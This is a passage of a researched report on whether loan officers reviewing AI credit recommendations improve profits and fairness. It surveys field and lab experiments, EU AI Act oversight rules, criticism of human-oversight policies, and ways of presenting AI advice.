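Evaluators found these cases partly by noticing what Wang and colleagues call "self-contradiction", where the factors that the algorithm highlights seem inconsistent. Suppose the bank's screen recommends refusing the electrician, and the main reasons it lists are low debts and two earlier loans repaid on time, both of which are in the electrician's favour. The model may have combined these facts with a third in some strange way, or somebody may have typed the income into the wrong field. The officer can see that this refusal needs another look without being better than the model at predicting defaults.

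Lu found that evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons were better at choosing when to disagree with it, so their overrides were more likely to correct a mistake. They didn't disagree much more often than evaluators who hadn't seen the reasons.

Wang and colleagues also found that differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better results. For example, an officer who always worries more about self-employed applicants than the model does will override many approvals of them, whether or not the model has made a mistake. Officers who always move a fixed share of the way towards the AI's score, a habit known as naive advice weighting, have a similar problem because they treat good and bad advice alike.

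Disagreeing with the AI too often made decisions worse. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples has 1,000 applicants, ten times as many as before. Its model recommends refusing 250 of them, of whom 170 would repay and 80 would default, and the bank earns 610,000 dollars if it always follows the model. For 30 of the 250, the model's reasons look contradictory, and 28 of these applicants would repay. One officer overrides the model only for those 30. Another approves those 30 and also half of the other 220, based on hunches unrelated to who will repay.

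| Refusals the officer overrides | Would repay | Would default | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 610,000 dollars |
| The 30 with contradictory reasons | 28 | 2 | 626,000 dollars |
| Those 30 and 110 others | 99 | 41 | 463,000 dollars |

The first 30 overrides gain the bank 16,000 dollars, but the other 110 lose it 163,000. Applicants the model refuses are much riskier than those it approves, so exceptions made without a good reason soon lose the bank more than the careful ones earned.

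In the experiment, the overrides mainly helped applicants who would have repaid. Lu reports fewer mistaken refusals and no significant increase in loans that went bad. Loan officers often have reasons to be too cautious, but here the evaluators' overrides reduced the kind of mistake that excess caution tends to cause.

The evidence about the effect of contradictory reasons is weaker than the evidence about the effect of showing reasons. Wang and colleagues controlled which evaluators saw the algorithm's reasons, but not whether those reasons looked contradictory, which depended on the application. Contradictions may appear mostly when the model's prediction is uncertain. If so, showing officers a reliable confidence figure might alert them just as well.

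The result also seems to conflict with the 2025 experiment by He and colleagues, in which explanations made lay participants accept more bad advice. Experience may account for the difference. Someone who reads loan files every day knows which reasons normally go with a refusal, while a lay participant may accept any reason that sounds financial. The mistakes may also have differed. In He and colleagues' experiment, the model's reasons may have fitted its recommendations well even on the three loans it got wrong.

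ASU News says the finding supports encouraging officers to question the AI. That could mislead a bank, because Lu says the benefit came from noticing inconsistencies rather than from general scepticism. A manager who only tells officers to challenge the model more often may get the results in the last row of the table.

### More facts and a reason to reread them

How useful an AI's explanation is to a loan officer depends on what other information is in the applicant's file. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) ran a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators received, whether evaluators worked with the AI, and whether its recommendations came with explanations.

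Evaluators significantly reduced the default rate, compared with the machine deciding alone, when they had both a large amount of information and the explanations. With only one of these, they did not improve on the machine's decisions.

According to Lu and Zhang, the combination made people rethink the case. An explanation drew evaluators' attention to one feature, and they connected it with others they had overlooked, which could correct the machine's mistake. For the electrician, the explanation might say that irregular income counted heavily against approval. If the officer also has two years of bank statements, they can check the months with low income and may find that work stops every January and that the electrician saves for it. An officer with only the short form can't check this, and one who has the statements but no explanation may never think to look at January.

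This may be another reason explanations didn't help the lay participants in He and colleagues' experiment. They could reread the file, but it contained only information that the model had already used.

The two field experiments only partly agree. Wang and colleagues report that evaluators and the algorithm did better together overall, while Lu and Zhang found a gain over the algorithm only when evaluators had both extensive information and explanations. Because Lu and Zhang worked on both studies and the designs are very similar, the results support each other less than results from unrelated teams and lenders would. Still, a bank that gives its officers explanations should probably also give them information to check the explanations against.

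### Soft information at a Chinese lender

At a lending company in Zhejiang province, loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI replaced them from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped the company's interest rates at 24%, which limited how much more it could charge risky borrowers, and competition pushed it towards a broader range of small businesses. The company then hired experienced loan officers from other institutions to make the final decisions with advice from the AI.

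*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what interest rate. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who helped prepare the application. The officer can change any part of the recommendation but has to write down the reasons.

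The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 it would have earned if the company had followed the AI. However, the officers' changes reduced profit on 43% of the loans. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the sample. Officers also tended to lend larger amounts for longer and at lower interest rates than the AI recommended.

The 9% is uncertain because nobody observed what would have happened if the company had followed the AI. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest. The officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%, and the borrower took 100,000. The loan earned 5,933 yuan. To estimate what it would have earned on the AI's terms, they assume that a borrower with half the limit would have borrowed half as much, which gives 3,491 yuan.

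But the AI's limit would also have let this borrower take the full 100,000 yuan. If the borrower had done so, the AI's higher interest rate would have earned the company about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's decision would have cost the company money. People with higher limits do borrow more in the company's data, but this may be partly because officers give higher limits to people who want more money. The estimates also assume that borrowers would have been equally likely to default under the AI's terms.

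The study provides better evidence about when officers do well than about how much they add on average. Errors in estimating the AI's profit matter less for comparisons between loans, as long as they are similar for both kinds of loan. Chen and colleagues had three research assistants classify 2,000 of the officers' written comments and trained a language model on the results to classify the rest. They then compared the officers' contribution to profit on different loans:

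| Feature of the loan | Difference in the officer's contribution, per 100,000 yuan lent |
|---|---|
| Comment mentions support from the borrower's family | +460 yuan |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +440 yuan |
| Comment is among the longest quarter | +370 yuan |
| Existing client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | +220 yuan |
| Comment discusses the prospects of the business | +220 yuan |
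| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1,000 yuan |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than usual for the time of day | −700 yuan |
| Employee handling the application works in a remote area | −600 yuan |

The first five are signs of soft information. One officer, for example, noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. A model can detect the rising debt but may not distinguish a finished renovation from a failing business. The gains are modest, and a long comment may be a sign of a careful officer rather than of valuable information. However, Chen and colleagues compared each officer's loans with other loans by the same officer, so permanent differences between officers can't explain the result.

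The results became much weaker when the researchers assumed that borrowers would take the same amount under the AI's terms whenever its limit allowed. Only two of the five signs of soft information were still clearly associated with a larger contribution from the officer, though all three signs of conflicting interests were still associated with a smaller one.

### When an approval is good for the officer

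Soft information can also give an officer an excuse to approve a loan they already want to approve. Suppose the electrician tells the officer about the two-year maintenance contract. If the contract is real, the risk of default is 10% and the bank should approve the loan. But if the electrician only hopes to get a contract, the risk is still 18%. An officer who is from the same town, or who needs another approval that day, may choose to believe the contract is real.

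The officer's pay can make this worse. Say that the officer receives 50 dollars for every approved loan and loses nothing when a borrower defaults. Approving the electrician is then worth 50 dollars to the officer whether the risk is 10%, 18% or 60%. If the bank instead deducts 350 dollars for each default, an approval is worth

50 − 350*p*

dollars to the officer on average, where *p* is the probability of default. This is above zero only when *p* is below 1/7, which is the bank's own cut-off. The officer now expects to gain 15 dollars by approving the electrician at a risk of 10% and to lose 13 dollars at 18%, so it pays to find out whether the contract exists.

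The Zhejiang company made a change of this kind on 1 July 2024. Until then, its formal evaluation of officers hadn't explicitly included loan quality, and a large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's approvals in real time. The new system gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months.

After the pay rules changed, comments about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains in profit than before. Loans to people from the officer's home province, and loans from remote areas, no longer had detectably worse results. But pressure to keep up with colleagues became more harmful, perhaps because officers still needed to approve many loans. All the officers switched to the new system at once, and the company separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time, so the new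 pay rules may not account for all of these differences.

Chen and colleagues also think some officers trusted the AI too little. The officers' contribution was 1,470 yuan lower per 100,000 lent when the borrower had loans from other institutions, which the AI is probably better at analysing. It was 480 yuan lower when officers asked for documents that the AI had already processed. One officer told the researchers that long experience gave officers "better judgement than the model".

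These measures don't clearly show distrust, because Jansen and colleagues' underwriters also did worse on complex loans and had no AI to distrust, and an officer may ask for a document because something in the file looks wrong. Chen and colleagues' evidence on tiredness has a similar weakness, but the results are what one would expect. Officers contributed 230 yuan less per 100,000 lent during the busiest hours and 380 yuan less around public holidays. After the pay change, officers did even worse on the loans that Chen and colleagues associate with distrust and tiredness. Making officers care more about defaults may therefore make them more inclined to trust their own judgment over the AI's.

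### Why officers might do better than lay participants

In several field studies, loan officers with AI advice did better than the AI would have done alone, while lay participants with AI advice generally did not. The comparison isn't exact, because the field studies measured profits and defaults on real loans, whereas most laboratory studies counted correct answers. The officers also differed from lay participants in several ways at once.

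The best-supported explanation is that loan officers improve on the AI's recommendation when they have information it lacks. Green and Chen's participants had no such information. Chen and colleagues' officers could ask about a lawsuit or a relative's willingness to help, and their decisions were more profitable when they recorded such information. The hotline workers studied by De-Arteaga and colleagues also had information the model lacked, and they caught many wrong risk scores. But extra information isn't enough by itself, since Lu and Zhang's evaluators didn't benefit from it until they also saw explanations.

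Experience probably helps officers ask useful questions and recognise odd reasons, but it doesn't make them better than a model at adding up the facts in a file. A model outperformed the underwriters in Jansen and colleagues' study. Chen and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Liu with the same result for loan officers at a small-business lender in China. Those officers used fewer facts than the model, combined them in simpler ways and gave too much weight to the most striking ones. Chen and colleagues couldn't test the effect of experience because the officers in their own study had similar backgrounds.

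Loan officers' higher pay isn't clearly an advantage. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had very little money at stake, but they also had nothing to gain from approving a bad loan. Officers with approval targets can gain from approving one, so their larger stakes can improve their decisions only if the lender rewards good decisions.

Accountability may have helped in Colombia, where committees reached more decisions as soon as they knew a score would follow. Officers in Zhejiang had to record their reasons, whereas lay participants rarely had to defend their answers. But like fear of blame, accountability can also make officers timid. None of these studies randomly varied accountability on its own.

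The quality of the model matters too, because a weak model leaves more mistakes for people to correct. The Zhejiang company's AI may have been too strict, because it recommended refusing most of the loans that officers went on to make, and the company lost its principal on very few of them. But the officers' better results can't come only from having worse models to correct. Wang and colleagues' evaluators improved on an algorithm that was already highly accurate, while He and colleagues' lay participants did not improve on an AI that was wrong on three loans out of ten.

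To test whether information or experience better explains the difference between loan officers and lay participants, researchers could give both groups the same applications and AI advice, and add interview notes to half of each group's files. If the notes helped both groups equally, information would explain more of the difference. If they helped only the officers, experience would matter mainly because it lets people use the notes.

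*Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025), a registered trial with a planned 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications, could answer part of this question. Half of the officers would work without AI, and the rest would use one of two versions of an assistant based on general AI models and trained on the bank's past loans. The researchers plan to record the officer's assessment, the assistant's assessment and the final decision, so they could see when officers follow the advice and how the approved loans turn out. The registry lists the trial as ongoing until September 2027 and gives no results.

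## Does human review make AI-assisted lending fairer?

Human review doesn't reliably make AI-assisted lending fairer. In one experiment, 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as one designed to be fair. In some field studies, loan officers have corrected wrongful refusals, but officers who correct them can still make more exceptions for one group of applicants than for another.

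One useful definition of fairness in lending is that people who are equally likely to repay have the same chance of getting a loan, whatever their gender, nationality or ethnicity.

### Three routes to an unfair decision

A model can make lending unfair even if it has no data on ethnicity, because other facts in a file, such as an address or a type of job, can reveal a good deal about someone's background. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tested credit models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression that used no sensitive characteristics approved members of a disadvantaged ethnic and social group at 67% of the rate for other applicants. Differences in risk don't fully explain this gap, because the group's approval rate was also 16.5 percentage points lower among people who would have repaid.

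A neural network predicted defaults better (an AUC of 0.79 instead of 0.73) but reduced the group's relative approval rate to 58%. Alcarva could raise that rate to 85% by giving some past applications more weight in training, which lowered the AUC by about 0.01. A lender can therefore fix much of this kind of unfairness in the model, without relying on loan officers to notice it.

Human reviewers can also be unfair. Loan officers may prefer applicants from the same place as them, as some at the Zhejiang lender may have done.

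The third route is harder to spot, because the officer and the model can each treat two groups alike when working separately, yet produce an unfair result together if the officer follows the advice more readily for one group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the electrician's bank for the same loan, and 90 in each group would repay. The model recommends approving 75 men and 75 women. An officer working alone would approve 90 of each, including everyone the model would approve. They therefore disagree about 15 men and 15 women, all of whom the model would refuse, though 10 in each group of 15 would repay.

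After seeing the advice, the officer gives way on six of the 15 men and 12 of the 15 women. Perhaps a warning about a woman's business sounds more believable to this officer. If the officer has no idea which of the 15 would repay, the results would typically be:

| Who decides | Men approved | Women approved | Men wrongly refused | Women wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 75 | 75 | 17 | 17 |
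| Officer alone | 90 | 90 | 7 | 7 |
| Officer with the model's advice | 84 | 78 | 11 | 15 |

An auditor who tested the model and the officer separately would find no difference between men and women. The bank would also have no financial reason to ask why the officer was stricter with women. With the usual gain of 1,000 dollars and loss of 6,000, it earns 49,000 dollars from the men and 57,000 from the women, because the extra men it approves are risky.

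### Risk scores and race in bail decisions

The idea that people may respond to the same advice differently for different groups comes from research on courts. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 lay participants to estimate how likely defendants were to miss a hearing or be arrested again if a court released them before trial. About 300 participants saw a risk score and the rest didn't. The score used five facts about the defendant, including age and previous convictions, but not race or gender. Participants also saw the defendant's race and gender, because judges do.

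When the score was lower than the average estimate of people who hadn't seen it, seeing it moved estimates about 60% of the way towards it for both Black and white defendants. When the score was higher, seeing it moved estimates 68% of the way for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. An unfavourable score therefore influenced estimates about 26% more when the defendant was Black.

The difference was small in percentage points. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it raised the average estimate by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.076). Green and Chen get a much lower p-value (0.003) when they count every estimate separately, but many of those estimates were about the same defendants, so they aren't independent.

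Participants also estimated a higher risk than the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants, and a lower risk for 29% of Black defendants and 37% of white defendants. Green and Chen detected no effect of race itself on these departures after accounting for other facts about the defendants. Participants added risk for previous arrests, convictions and missed hearings, although the score already included much of this history. Black defendants in the data had more of all three on average, so counting this history twice hurt Black defendants more.

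A loan officer could make the same mistake without having any view about the group. Suppose the bank's model already lowers an applicant's score for a short credit history. If the officer sees the score and then marks the applicant down again for the same reason, this will hurt recent immigrants more than people who have borrowed in the country all their lives.

Researchers can't run this test on the Lending Club data, which doesn't include race or gender. The Kaggle data includes applicants' gender, but the answers counted as correct are one company's past decisions, so the data can't show whether that company was unfair to women.

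### Bankers with a fair and a discriminatory AI

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 705 professionals in banking and 706 in human resources, half of them in Germany and half in Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

To observe how borrowers behaved, the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public and gave each a "loan" of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points. The borrowers could send back any amount, and returned 108 points on average. They also added up numbers for five minutes so that the human-resources professionals could "hire" the best performers.

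Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and a score for a short "interview" questionnaire. Bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers returned. About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades for each applicant from one of two AIs:

- The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality.
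- The "generic" AI used both. It gave men much better grades for gender, and Germans somewhat better grades for nationality.

The researchers told people which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't make people more sceptical. Professionals followed the two AIs equally often, and those who had used the generic AI rated it as no less fair. They weren't following either AI closely, though. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. For the bankers, this was expensive:

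| Advice | Bankers | Average points returned by the borrowers they chose | Average if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 225 | 109 | |
| Fair AI | 239 | 107 | 115 |
| Generic AI | 241 | 110 | 120 |

Without AI, the two professions together chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes a switch to discrimination against women with the generic AI, but the detailed results in the later report show that switch only among male professionals.

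The results for nationality are more consistent. Professionals chose Italian applicants less often when they used the generic AI. The fair AI didn't remove German professionals' preference for German applicants, so people can stay biased even when the advice isn't. Professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one, contrary to some researchers' fear that people would use accurate, unbiased grades as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely.

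### Did the reviewers fail?

The EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well, because professionals knew that the generic AI used gender and nationality and could freely override it, yet it still shifted their choices.

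Human review probably reduced discrimination compared with letting the generic AI decide alone. The AI would have favoured men heavily, but its advice shifted the professionals' decisions only slightly in that direction. Review helped only because people ignored much of the advice, good and bad, so they also lost most of the AI's accuracy.

The pay scheme also gave people a reason to accept the discrimination. They earned more if they picked better borrowers, and following the generic AI would have produced higher returns than following the fair one. The difference may be smaller with new applicants, since the researchers didn't test the models on data kept out of training. When people were asked whether it was acceptable in this study to choose by gender or nationality, their average answer was close to "rarely". A bank that wants its officers to correct discrimination would have to tell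 them that this matters more than a slightly better return.

The evidence on lending is weaker than the total of 1,411 suggests. Bankers without AI showed no detectable preference by gender or nationality, and the main estimates of how the AIs changed discrimination combine bankers with human-resources staff. The borrowers in the study also chose how generous to be, whereas real borrowers often default because they have run out of money.

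In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said their role was to represent their employer, and they didn't want to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. This suggests that an employer's instructions may affect fairness more than the option to override does.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight as one of its protections against discrimination. Annex III (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) classes as high-risk AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, except when lenders use it to detect fraud. The rule covers "natural persons", so it would apply to a model that scores the electrician but not to one that scores only companies.

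Article 14 contains the oversight duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
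- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

For the electrician's application, the officer would need to understand what the 18% score leaves out and be free to approve the loan anyway. The Act's stricter rule, that two people must confirm a result, applies to certain biometric identification systems, not to credit scoring.

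These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by a machine.

Article 14 requires that people can override the AI, but it doesn't set a minimum for how many of its mistakes they must catch or require lenders to compare overrides between groups. The officer in the example with 100 men and 100 women could understand the model, have full authority to override it and know about automation bias, and still wrongly refuse more women. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine argued that the law should require tests of whether human oversight works. In their experiment, people didn't learn to disregard poor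 recommendations even after several rounds with an explanation of the algorithm.

### Can an oversight rule do harm?

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Yiling Chen, thinks such rules can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasize that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

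Green argues that when people object that an algorithm may be wrong or biased, organisations answer that staff can override it, although most of the evidence suggests that staff can't reliably tell when they should. This answer eases people's concerns without fixing the algorithm, so an organisation may adopt a system that it would otherwise have had to improve or abandon.

Oversight also changes who gets the blame. Suppose the electrician's bank knows that its model overstates the risk of lending to self-employed women. It keeps the model and assures critics that an officer reviews every refusal. The officers, who see hundreds of files a week, confirm nearly all the refusals. If a newspaper uncovers the pattern, the bank can say that its officers should have used their judgment, although its managers chose the model and set the workload.

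Green finds a similar problem in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court held that judges could consider a risk score in sentencing because they kept their discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score is useless unless it can change some sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to justify that influence.

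Under Green's alternative, a government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed kind of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could start. Green says much of the analysis also applies outside government. Private banks don't normally seek public approval for their credit models, but a financial regulator could ask them for the same evidence. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) has also called many common assumptions about human oversight too optimistic.

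Green's evidence that oversight can increase unfairness comes mainly from courts, where findings are mixed. Green cites studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so introducing the scores widened racial gaps. But an analysis of Kentucky's 2011 law, which Green and Chen discuss, found that risk scores had no effect on racial disparities there.

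### The reply from lending

Lending provides some of the better evidence for human review. Evaluators reduced mistaken refusals in the field experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu, and human review narrowed a gender gap in the one by Lu and Zhang. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, also concludes from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable, especially in ambiguous cases.

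These findings count against a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. They fit better with Green's proposal, which would allow human review where there is evidence that it works. The evaluators' performance depended on the information they had, so a bank that gives its officers only a score and an "override" button can't cite these findings as evidence that its own oversight works.

Fewer wrongful refusals also don't guarantee equal treatment. If the model wrongly refuses equal numbers of men and women, and officers correct 28 of those refusals, 22 for men and 6 for women, both groups are better off than under the model alone. But the bank now wrongly refuses 16 more women than men.

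Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the decisions people make with AI, in addition to testing the AI itself. By doing this, the bank in the earlier example would find that its officer had overridden nine of the model's 25 refusals for men but only three of 25 for women. It could then reread those files to see whether the men had better reasons for an exception. A bank that doesn't record its applicants' ethnicity can't make the same check for ethnic groups.

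## When and in what form should the AI give its advice?

People who make every decision themselves with an AI's advice usually do worse than the better of the two would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Other researchers have tried to improve the results by changing the form or timing of the advice. Only one of the changes described below has been tested on people who work in lending.

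### How large is the shortfall?

Vaccaro and colleagues compared results using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people without it, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (margin of error 0.07 to 0.39).

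| Experiments | Person with AI, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 |

The last two rows matter most for lenders. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI alone was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. But they identified 81% of birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

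A loan officer who sees only the facts the model used is probably like the people judging hotel reviews, but one who has also interviewed the applicant may be closer to the people judging birds.

A lender that must keep a person in charge, perhaps for legal reasons, may care more about the gain of 0.64 over people alone. A lender also doesn't know in advance whether its officers or its model would do better, whereas the researchers could check afterwards which had done better.

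An October 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found much the same for generative AI. AI agents searched for studies and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The update leaves out simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about ordinary credit scores and more about the assistants that draft credit memos.

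In the update, combinations of a person and an AI did better when the two handled different parts of the work. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. Neither analysis can show that dividing the work caused the better results, because the experiments that divided it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy (2025)*, a response to the first analysis, argues that researchers should pay more attention to whether people learn from working with an AI. It also points out that combining independent human and AI judgments with a statistical formula reliably beats either alone. A bank could do this by asking officers for an estimate and using a formula to combine it with the model's score, but the formula would then make the final judgment instead of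 the officer.

### A yes or no instead of a score

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) shows that people can make better decisions when the AI tells them only whether an applicant's risk score is above or below a cut-off than when it shows them the score itself. The score contains more information, but people misuse it, and the simpler message can correct for that.

Take the loan officer who always moves 60% of the way from a first estimate to the AI's score. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, 32% of those the model placed above the bank's 14% cut-off would default, and about 3% of those below it. If the officer sees only "above" or "below", these averages take the place of the score. The table adds a baker to the electrician and the plumber:

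| | First estimate | AI's score | Final estimate with the score | Final estimate with the message | Real risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 20% | 12% | 15.2%: refuse | 9.6%: approve | 12% |
| Plumber | 8% | 18% | 14.0%: approve | 22.4%: refuse | 18% |
| Electrician | 10% | 18% | 14.8%: refuse | 23.2%: refuse | 10% |

The message corrects the officer's decisions on the baker and the plumber. Their scores are close to the cut-off, so the scores change the officer's estimate only a little. The message changes it more because it groups these two applicants with clearer cases.

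It makes things worse for the electrician, whose maintenance contract the model doesn't account for. An officer who saw the message would approve this loan only if they gave the AI a weight below about 0.19, compared with below 0.54 for an officer who saw the score.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if an officer weighs the evidence wrongly and the bank knows the officer's first estimate, the bank can always find a cut-off at which the message works better than the score. Banks rarely know that estimate, but they can approximate such a cut-off with the one that someone with only the AI's score would use, which is 14% here. The approximation is good if small changes to the cut-off barely affect who follows the message, and if those who follow it are fairly typical.

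They tested the idea in late 2024 on 149 American loan officers, underwriters and loan processors, who had 12 years' experience on average. Each judged 50 real applications to the lender Home Credit, ten in each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. The score was the model's estimate of the chance of repayment. Because both kinds of mistake cost the same, the cut-off recommended under the theory was 50%.

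| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 67% |

The message with the recommended cut-off did better than the score by four percentage points, or three after adjusting for which applications the specialists happened to get. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the message. They had been giving the AI too little weight, and the message helped mainly because it led them to approve more applicants who would repay.

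The specialists would still have done better by copying the model, which was right 82% of the time. But the main reason for a bank to keep specialists is that they may know things about applicants that the model doesn't, and in this experiment they didn't. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe a 2025 study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which simplifying the AI's output in a similar way didn't help lay participants check facts.

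A lender that wants to try this needs a well-calibrated model and a cut-off based on its own costs, which for the electrician's bank is an 86% chance of repayment rather than 50%. The lender also needs to know how often its officers have useful soft information. The electrician's bank shows the score and a recommendation together, which the trial didn't test.

### A different cut-off for each officer

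Loan specialists differed a lot in how they used the AI. Those with less experience did worse without it but gained more from it. Men gained more than women, although men and women did equally well without it. When the specialists could choose, 69 wanted the score, 45 wanted a yes-or-no message and 35 wanted no AI.

Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore used each person's past decisions to estimate which cut-off would suit them best. The best cut-off was still 50% for 55% of the specialists, but 30% of them would do better with a cut-off of 70%, and 15% with a cut-off of 30%. For example, a specialist who is too quick to approve may need a message that recommends approval less often. They predict that personal cut-offs would add another 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, but they calculated this from the first trial's data.

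Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) designed a second trial to test this, registered as *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*. They planned to recruit 200 to 300 loan specialists and observe how each decided with different kinds of advice. Half would then get personal cut-offs, a quarter would get the general cut-off from the theory, and the remaining quarter would get whichever kind of advice had worked best on average. The registry lists no results.

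To copy this, a lender would need a record of each officer's decisions and the outcomes of those loans, ideally with a first estimate the officer made before seeing the advice. A drawback of personal cut-offs is that two officers could see opposite messages about the same electrician, whose chances would then depend even more on who opened the file.

### Advice only when it should help

An AI could also withhold advice that is unlikely to help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built such a system for pretrial decisions, using the risk model from Green and Chen's earlier experiments. In those experiments, people's first estimates were at least as close to the outcome as the model's in 66% of cases.

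The system adds a second model, which uses the defendant's details, the risk score and the person's first estimate to predict whether the score will be closer to the truth than that estimate. If so, the person sees the score and can revise the estimate. Otherwise, the first estimate is final. Noti and Chen trained the second model on 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made without advice.

They tested it on 1,096 people on Mechanical Turk, who each judged 50 defendants and always gave their own estimate first.

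| When people saw the risk score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random times | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the second model predicted it would help | 0.781 |
| Only when it was in fact closer to the outcome | 0.825 |
| Risk model alone | 0.801 |

Selective advice closed about three-quarters of the gap between unaided people and the risk model, compared with about three-fifths for constant advice. The result in the fifth row can't be achieved in practice, because nobody can know the outcome in advance.

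Noti and Chen conclude that people with selective advice performed about as well as the risk model. This conclusion depends partly on a second measure, the average distance between the estimate and the outcome, on which people did slightly better than the model. But this measure rewards exaggeration, since someone who believes the risk is 20% gets the best expected result by answering 0%. On the Brier score, which rewards honest estimates, people still did worse than the model.

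People also followed advice more often when they saw it less often. The selective system showed them the score in 37% of cases. When that score differed from their own estimate, they adopted the exact score 74% of the time, compared with 31% for people who always saw it. Part of the difference may be that the selective system showed the score when people's own estimates looked poor. But even among people who saw the score at random times, those who happened to see it less often followed it more. A bank whose officers ignore constant warnings might try giving fewer of them.

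Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30% as "high risk". By that measure, people with selective advice wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who did not violate their terms as high risk, compared with 38% for people who always saw the score. But people with selective advice also missed more of the defendants who did violate their terms, 51% compared with 42%.

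If the same rates applied to the electrician's bank, it would gain many good customers but also have some more defaults. With the bank's usual gains and losses, selective advice would be worth having as long as fewer than about 21% of applicants would default. With riskier applicants, selective advice would lose the bank money even though the estimates were more accurate overall.

Noti and Chen didn't test the system on loans. To train it, a lender would need thousands of first estimates from its own officers, along with the loan outcomes, but it has no outcomes for the applicants it refused. It would also have to retrain the system as its officers' judgment changed, because they may learn from the advice they see.

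### Giving each case to a person or the AI

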